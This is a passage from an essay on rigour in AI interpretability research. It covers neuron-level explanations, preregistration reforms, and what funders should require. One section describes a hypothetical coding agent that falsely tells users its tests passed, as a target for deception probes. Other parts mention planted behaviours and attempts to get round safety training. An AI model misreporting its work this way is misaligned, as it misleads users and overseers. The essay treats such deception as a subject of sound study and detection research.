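Two other studies support the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and it promotes "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%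 or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's, because a neuron could do unrelated jobs on different occasions without ever doing two at once.

The critics were mostly asking a different question. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Stanford researcher Chris Potts thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, though he had written the year before that the field's success stories were increasing quickly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

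Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons that have a short description and Hilton's is the share of the model's computation that anyone can explain. Similarly, every transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied does something simple, but a list of what each one does would not explain how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

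inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured yet another quantity, the number of neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 90% of those 286,000 had good descriptions, more than 28,000 would still lack one, and nobody would yet have explained how the rest work together.

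Neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steer models about as well as trained methods do, and help auditors find planted behaviours. A pragmatist would therefore use neurons for some jobs and not others, but their usefulness doesn't settle the disagreement about understanding.

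A more decisive experiment would replace many neurons at once. Researchers would write a description of each neuron based on its activations on ordinary text. Then, without revising the descriptions, they would run the model on new text, replacing every neuron's activation with the value its description predicts. They could begin with one layer and add more, since small errors may build up. If each of 40 layers preserved 95% of what the next one needed and the losses multiplied, only 13% would be left at the end. Shuffling the descriptions among the neurons in each layer would provide a baseline.

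If describing neurons explains the model, the model's loss should stay close to normal even when all its layers are replaced. If Hilton is right, the model should perform only as well as one trained with a tiny fraction of the computing power, even if each description looks good on its own. The labelling study that inneratom-ai plans would check the 90% figure, but it could not show which prediction is correct.

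The new text should include material unlike anything used to write the descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests gibberish, invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get round its safety training. The same post proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. To test this, two groups of forecasters could predict which attempts to get round the safety training will succeed. One group would see only the prompts, and the other would also see the neuron descriptions and activations. If Potts's objection is right, the second group will do no better.

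## What reviewers and funders should require

After the disputes over false positives and circular analysis, neuroscientists and psychologists changed how they plan, report and publish their studies. Reviewers and funders of interpretability research can borrow several of these reforms, though some have worked better than others.

### What brain imaging and psychology changed

The Organization for Human Brain Mapping set up a committee, COBIDAS, to write standards for MRI research. *Can We Standardize Clinical Functional Neuroimaging Procedures?* lists the seven areas the standards cover: experimental design, image acquisition, preprocessing, statistical modelling, results, data sharing and reproducibility. In *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI*, Nichols, Das and colleagues (2017) explain that the committee did not prescribe how to run each kind of experiment,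 because the best design depends on the question. The only practice it recommended to everyone was complete reporting, including unsuccessful analyses of the same data.

The committee also asked researchers to share the statistical map of the whole brain instead of only the areas that passed a threshold. The file is about a megabyte, and it lets readers see the results that fell below the threshold. An interpretability paper could likewise report a probe's score at every layer.

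Preregistration is more demanding because researchers must publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals have adopted it. Researchers can still add exploratory analyses once they have the data.

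### Did the reforms work?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

Unpublished failures could explain the whole gap only if they were extremely common. Suppose 44% of all studies succeed and journals publish every success. To get a literature with 96% successes, only about one in 30 of the failed studies could reach print, because

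0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 1/30) ≈ 0.96

So part of the gap probably has other causes. Some researchers may have adjusted their analyses until the hypothesis held, and others may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted.

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science. Results supported 79% of hypotheses in ordinary papers and 54% in registered reports. But they had only ten registered reports, and when they counted just the first hypothesis in each paper, the difference was not statistically significant (86% against 70%, p = 0.095).

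Preregistration seems to have less effect when no journal has agreed in advance to publish the results. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from one leading journal and found only two without deviations. Nine disclosed none of their deviations. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a similar check of 92 published studies that used EEG, which records brain activity through the scalp, and reports that only 15 had fully followed their plans. Peter Clayson, who led that check, said preregistration was "not the panacea we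 were hoping it would be", though he attributed the deviations to lack of time rather than fraud. Adoption has also been slow. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of research on one EEG signal, found that the share of studies with a preregistered analysis plan rose from 3% in 2020 to 15% in 2025.

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that registered reports outperformed comparison papers when reviewers rated them on 19 criteria. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes the same study more cautiously, saying that registered reports did as well or better on every criterion. This is modest evidence that the format itself improves research, because the Center promotes the format and careful researchers may be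 more likely to choose it.

Few studies have measured whether any of these reforms makes results easier to reproduce. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 studies of such reforms. Only 15 measured reproducibility directly. Most of the others measured something that might help, such as whether researchers shared their data. Only five of the 105 were randomised experiments.

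Weak evidence suggests that a plan is most useful when somebody reviews it beforehand, checks the paper against it, and publishes the result whatever it is.

### What AI conferences and funders ask for now

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. The *Paper Checklist* (NeurIPS, 2026) asks whether the main claims match the results, including how far the results can be expected to generalise. Authors may mention more ambitious goals if they make clear that the paper does not achieve them. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason for rejection, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. NeurIPS also has a submission category for negative results.

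These rules are sensible but general. An author could honestly answer "yes" to the question about claims without having compared a probe with a random network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow designed for interpretability. Researchers should:

1. State the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error.
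2. Report how much error remains in the explanation they chose.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and report the whole set if it does not.
4. Give the uncertainty, for example by resampling the prompts or varying the analysis.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain.

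Researchers don't have to use the paper's formal notation, but they should be able to explain these choices if asked. The workflow would catch most of the statistical problems described so far. It doesn't cover when researchers are justified in using a psychological word, which matters a lot for current funding.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has invited proposals for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering models away from it. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a notice to its researchers, lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform baselines and work in realistic situations as well as on academic benchmarks. These are good criteria, but one of the call's examples of deception is a model that "knowingly" gives misleading advice. A probe that predicts bad advice would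 not show that the model knew the advice was bad, so applicants should say how they will distinguish a model that knows its advice is bad from one that is mistaken.

The *Digital Minds Newsletter* reports that Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call on potential AI sentience offered research fellowships, career fellowships and project grants, with introspection among its priorities. Since researchers use at least four definitions of introspection, a funder should ask each applicant which one they will test.

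### Requirements for each level of claim

Some requirements apply to every claim. Researchers should name the strongest rival explanation and state which models and kinds of input the claim covers. They should report the main result on data they did not use to choose the probe, layer or feature, give its uncertainty, and say how many alternatives they tried. The other requirements depend on which of the five levels the claim reaches:

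| Claim | What researchers must state | Controls | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | The property, and what else the probe might be reading | Random networks; inputs on which the property and its rival come apart | The probe follows the rival property, or does no better than on random networks |
| The model uses it | Which output should change, in which direction and by how much | Random directions of matched size; tasks that should not change | The effect is within the range of the random directions |
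| A particular mechanism uses it | What each part does, and which other circuits could explain the behaviour | A network with a known mechanism; interventions for which the rival circuits predict different results | The predictions fail, or a rival circuit does equally well |
| The mechanism deserves a mental word | A test that defines the word, and the plainer description it has to beat | New situations where the two descriptions predict different behaviour; forecasts by people who see only the transcript | The plainer description predicts the behaviour equally well |
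| There is an experience | The theory that links this function to experience, and which result would make experience less likely | All the controls for the function; a system that lacks it | The function is missing, or systems that the theory counts as unconscious also have it |

Researchers should set error thresholds before they run the test. More mistakes are acceptable from a probe that sorts prompts than from one that triggers an investigation, so no single threshold would suit every paper.

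When a paper lacks a control, the best remedy is usually to weaken the claim. A reviewer can accept the paper and ask for "the refusal mechanism" to be changed to "a direction that affects refusals on these prompts". Joshi and colleagues recommend matching the wording of causal claims to the evidence, and this works equally well for claims about AI minds.

Nobody can test directly for experience, so at the last level reviewers should accept only conditional claims, such as "if global workspace theory is right and applies to software, this result makes experience more likely".

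### One proposal, from weak to fundable

Suppose a team writes in a grant application, "We will detect deceptive intent in a frontier model." The team has not said which model it will study or what it means by deception or intent, so it could find a feature that is active on a few lies and claim success.

In a second version, the team promises a probe that separates deceptive answers from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.95. The project could now fail, but the target may be too easy. If the deceptive answers come from prompts that tell the model to lie, the probe only has to detect the instruction.

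For the third version, the team chooses a situation in which an AI agent writes software, runs tests on it, and tells the user whether they passed. The team counts a report as deceptive if the agent wrongly tells the user the tests passed, but the same model reads the test log correctly when simply asked what it shows. If the model misreads the log then too, the team counts the report as a mistake.

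Claiming that the model intends to mislead requires another test. A model that misreports in order to mislead the user should do so less often when the user can see the log, and the team predicts that the rate of deceptive reports will fall by at least half. Mentioning the log might itself make the model more careful, so in a control prompt the team tells the model that there is a log but the user cannot open it.

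The strongest rival explanation for a successful probe is that it detects failed tests, since every deceptive report follows one. The team will compare deceptive reports with honest reports of failed tests. They will also check the probe on mistaken reports, because a probe that responds equally to those is not specific to deception. To see how much a probe can decode from the words alone, the team will train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights.

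The team sets the probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of honest reports, then tests it on new kinds of programming task. The project succeeds only if the probe flags at least half of the deceptive reports, and at least 10 percentage points more than a language model that reads the transcript and has the same false alarm rate. If the probe flagged 60% of 400 deceptive reports, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points, small enough to distinguish the result from 50%.

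The team should also say what this would mean in practice. If 1% of reports are deceptive, 10,000 reports would produce 60 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The probe could help people choose which reports to check, but they shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of deception.

The fundable version reads:

> We will test whether a probe can detect when a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, although the same model reads the log correctly when asked. We will use new kinds of task and compare the probe with a monitor that reads the transcript. The probe fails if it catches fewer than half of these reports or beats the monitor by less than 10 points. We will use the word "intent" only if deceptive reports fall by half when the user can see the log, but do not fall by half when the log is only mentioned. We will publish the result either way.

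This is a much smaller promise than the original sentence, but the funder will be able to tell whether the project succeeded. The funder could also pay in two stages. In the first, the team would measure how often the models make such reports. If they almost never do, the team should choose another situation before building a probe.

### What funders should pay for

Researchers have little reason to repeat someone else's experiment, so funders should set aside money for it. Perhaps a tenth of a programme's budget would be enough for a different team to repeat its most important results, using a different model where possible. The second team should also repeat the experiment on the original model with the original settings. Otherwise, as with the two introspection experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, nobody will know whether a different result comes from the model, the layer or the scoring.

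Funders are also well placed to run blind tests. They could commission a shared collection of models for auditing games, some with planted behaviours and some without, and keep secret what was planted in each model until every team has submitted its findings. A small university group could not afford to build such a collection for one paper, but dozens of groups could use it.

Adversarial collaborations would suit the dispute over introspection. A funder could pair a researcher who thinks models can recognise changes to their own activations with one who thinks they only detect that something is unusual. The two would agree on prompts, models and scoring for a test in which the model has to distinguish an injected thought from an altered prompt. Before running the test, each would write down what they would conclude if the model scored at chance. Both might keep their theories, as in the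 brain-imaging collaboration, but readers would know which predictions had failed.

Funders should also require teams to publish null results. Suppose 20 teams each look for a deception feature in a model that has none, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers may see one positive result and none of the 19 failures. A funder could hold back the last payment until the team has posted a full report, whatever it found. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes joint schemes, tried by some funders and journals, in which researchers apply for a grant and a registered report at the same time. An interpretability funder could try this with a journal rather than a conference, since most AI conferences review only finished papers.

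### Exploratory work and very large models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its workflow. Reviewers should also exempt modest reports of what researchers observed, but not a claim such as "We found the model's deception features", even in a paper labeled exploratory. Researchers can make later testing much easier by setting aside some of their prompts before they start exploring.

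For very large models, the compute required depends on the control. Shuffling a probe's labels or rotating the activations doesn't require retraining the model, and researchers can resample activations they have already saved. A copy with random weights takes about as much compute to run as the original but needs no training, and 20 copies can be enough.

Controls that require the model to write long answers take more compute. If an experiment uses 180 runs, repeating it with 20 random directions takes another 3,600. Researchers could first use a shorter task to check whether random directions have any effect, then run the full comparison on a smaller model from the same family. That would be reasonable evidence, but they should state in the paper that the full control has not been run on the large model. Even a large laboratory may not be able to train 20 new sparse autoencoders on a frontier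 model. Researchers who can't train that many can train two or three and report how large the difference is, without calling it statistically significant.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Companies publish some of the most important interpretability results on models whose activations outsiders cannot see. For its workspace paper, Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene and colleagues. This worked better than ordinary peer review in one respect, because Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still changing. They put later findings in italics, so readers can see which results came after their first draft. But the company chose the commentators, and they still depend on it to test any rival explanation they find. Companies could let an outside body, such as a conference, choose at least one commentator.

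Shared code lets reviewers find mistakes such as the misplaced ablation described earlier, which zeroed an attention head's output at the wrong point. It also lets other researchers apply exactly the same method to open models. But people outside the company still can't verify its numbers, because they can't run the code on the same activations.

Replication on open models is the best of these remedies for claims about language models in general. It can also take little compute, since Nanda found that the Jacobian lens seems to work well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens each. But when a replication fails on an open model, as some of Nanda's did on Qwen, the reason may be only that the models differ. Even a successful replication does not confirm the original measurements.

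To check a claim about one closed model, outsiders need at least indirect access. They could send the company a finished analysis, including its null models and failure criteria, and the company could run it and return the full output. Outsiders could keep the answers to the test prompts secret until they receive the output. They would still have to trust the company to run the code honestly, but it could no longer choose the analysis after seeing the results. If a company refuses, reviewers can still accept its paper, provided the company states in the abstract that nobody outside has checked the result.

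### Speed, box-ticking and money

Extra controls take time, and some researchers will object that these rules would slow down a field in which models change every few months. A registered report would be a poor fit for a model that may be obsolete before the reviewers reply. But preregistration itself need not cause much delay. In the comparison of 193 pairs of psychology studies, journals took an average of 258 days to accept the preregistered ones and 269 days to accept the others. A researcher can write a one-page plan in an afternoon and post it with a timestamp. A company that has to decide this week whether to release a model can still act on incomplete evidence, as long as it reports which level of claim the evidence supports. False results may cause more delay than these rules, since other teams can spend months building on a mislabeled feature.

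A more serious objection is that researchers may treat these requirements as box-ticking. The psychology studies found that many researchers posted a plan, departed from it and did not say so. A yes-or-no question such as "Did you use a null model?" invites the same behaviour. Reviewers should instead ask what the null model scored and which result would have made the authors withdraw the claim. One reviewer should also be responsible for comparing the paper with its plan. Clayson similarly suggests that journals find reviewers who are committed to checking preregistrations carefully.

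Whether the rules would favour rich laboratories depends on the claim being tested. A student can test a probe on a small open model against 20 random networks with very little computing power. Testing claims about mechanisms in frontier models costs far more, but it already did before anyone asked for controls. Funders can reduce the gap. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, from Schmidt Sciences, offers computing resources, help with software engineering and credits for using commercial models. Schmidt Sciences also offers access to computing in a separate programme on trustworthy AI, but that programme is most interested in proposals for $1 million to more than $5 million, which large teams are better placed to write. It could balance this with small grants for replications and controls. The rules on outside checking would mostly burden the companies, which can afford to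 comply.
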